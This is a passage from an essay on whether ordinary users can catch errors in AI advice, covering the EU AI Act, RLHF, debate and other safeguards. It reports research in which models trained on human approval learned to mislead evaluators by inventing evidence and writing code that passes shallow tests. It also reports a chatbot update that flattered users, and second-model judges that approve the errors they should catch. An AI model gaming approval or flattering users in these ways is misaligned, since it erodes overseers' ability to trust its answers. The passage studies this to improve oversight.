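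The EU's AI Act treats ability and training as necessary for overseeing an AI's recommendations, but it doesn't require either when the advice concerns a person's own health or money. This doesn't show that lawmakers expect ordinary users to catch errors. They may have considered general chatbots less dangerous, or thought that people should be free to ask what they like. The Act also leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place.

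Even the stricter rules rely heavily on human judgment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on what providers must do and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also describes difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs and still did much worse when the recommendations contained errors.

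### Training on users' approval

Users' failure to notice errors can also affect what later models learn, because developers train models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing error, this training can reward both equally.

The user in the 1,000-answer example approves of 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so their overall approval is:

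Approval rate = 80% × share of answers that are right + 70% × share that are wrong

If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, this user's approval rises only from 78% to 79%. A warmer or more confident style that made the user two percentage points more likely to approve of each answer would increase the reward by twice as much, without improving accuracy. A model could gain still more by learning which kinds of error people tend to miss.

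In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then paid people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, evaluators were more likely to approve the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

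These models are now old, and their developers had not tried to prevent the problem. The evaluators also had little time. But people who ask a chatbot about a tax form are often in a hurry too, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak. A more capable model may be better at finding persuasive arguments.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

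This episode offers evidence for both sides of the argument about user oversight. Ratings of single answers did not reveal the problem and probably contributed to it. But users then complained publicly in large numbers, and the company acted within days. The flattery was easy to recognize because it appeared in many conversations and required no expertise to see. A model that slightly understated the urgency of chest pain would be unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

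Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding answers that a program can check, as with arithmetic or code. Most personal advice can't be checked this way, so researchers are also trying to help non-experts judge models that know more than they do. One method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Participants judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI advisor. The gain was smaller for people who began with skeptical views about the pandemic.

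Debate means a lay user doesn't have to find the advisor's error alone, because an opponent is motivated to find it. But debate takes longer than reading one answer, and it may work less well as the gap in ability between user and advisor grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker LLMs oversee stronger ones in four games. When the gap was large enough for the stronger side to win about ten of every 11 contests that favored neither side, the overseer succeeded in 52% of debates but in fewer than 14% of attempts at each of the other games. The overseers were all LLMs, so the result is only indirect evidence about lay users.

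### What can be said for relying on users

Users catch some errors, including some that only they can catch. An expert reviewing a transcript wouldn't know that a patient lives alone, or that a tenant's landlord is also her uncle. Users can supply a missing fact, object to a wrong assumption or decide that a risk isn't worth taking. These are good reasons to make advice easy to question, even if few users will find its factual mistakes.

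Advice can also help people who never notice an error, as long as the advisor is right more often than they would have been without it. Students in the quiz by Pak and colleagues scored much higher with an error-prone chatbot than without one. But the benefit depends on what people would have done instead. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who used ordinary sources did at least as well as those who used chatbots.

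Some people have no other source of advice. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between guessing and asking a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Removing the chatbot because users can't spot its mistakes could do that tenant more harm than the mistakes would. This is an argument for offering imperfect advice, but not evidence that users' checking makes it safe. A company that makes this argument should weigh the benefits against the harm on the assumption that users will miss most of the errors.

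Moving all the responsibility to companies would also have a drawback. A company that had to pay for its chatbot's wrong statements but not for its omissions might train it to say very little. In *IatroBench*, models already caused more harm by leaving out what a patient needed than by recommending something wrong, and a stricter rule on false statements could lead them to leave out more.

### Safeguards that work without the user noticing

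Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that help users react to an answer from measures that improve the answer before anyone sees it. Preventing errors has an advantage over relying on users to reject them. In the example with 100 wrong answers in 1,000, the user rejected 30 wrong answers but also 180 right ones. A developer who cut the error rate from 10% to 7% would prevent as many errors without causing the user to lose any right answers.

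| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Basing answers on approved documents | Statements that contradict the organization's own policy | Misread documents, and facts the user never mentioned |
| Checking answers automatically | Errors that a database can expose, such as invented cases | Weak arguments and most omissions |
| Asking follow-up questions | Advice based on an incomplete description | Facts the chatbot doesn't know to ask about |
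| Having a professional review the answer | Errors that require knowledge of the field | Errors the professional misses |
| Auditing answers to many users | Patterns that no single user can see | Rare mistakes |
| Making the company liable | Repeated errors, if the company responds to claims | Errors that nobody discovers |

A system that had to base its replies on Air Canada's website would probably have avoided the airline's error, because the correct policy was already posted there. But looking up documents doesn't guarantee a right answer. The system that Chanda and colleagues tested retrieved and cited medical texts, and was still wrong in about one decision in eight.

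Automatic checks suit errors that can be tested definitively, such as citations of nonexistent cases. GPT-5 found every nonexistent case in Liu and colleagues' benchmark when it could search legal databases, so a legal chatbot could check its own draft this way and remove fake citations before the user saw them. Using a second LLM to judge advice more generally is less reliable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a second model may approve the errors it is supposed to catch.

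Follow-up questions bring out facts that users didn't know were important and couldn't have identified by reading carefully. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, they also made people more willing to accept wrong answers. A company that adds them should therefore measure whether the advice improves enough to make up for the lost caution.

Professional review is the most familiar protection, but it is also the hardest to provide for everyone. Professionals can miss errors too, as any human checker can. The primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Reviewers would do more good by focusing on a few dangerous topics, such as chest pain or court deadlines, where errors are common enough to find and serious enough to justify the delay.

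Audits can find what individual users have no way of noticing, such as a difference between the investment advice given to men and to women. The AI Act requires a version of this from organizations that use high-risk systems, which must monitor how the systems perform, report serious incidents, and suspend any system that may present a risk. A company running a general chatbot could voluntarily do something similar by regularly testing it on cases with known answers and asking a sample of users what happened after they took its advice. The follow-up would be especially useful in medicine, where the company has the conversation, the doctor sees the outcome, and nobody routinely links the two.
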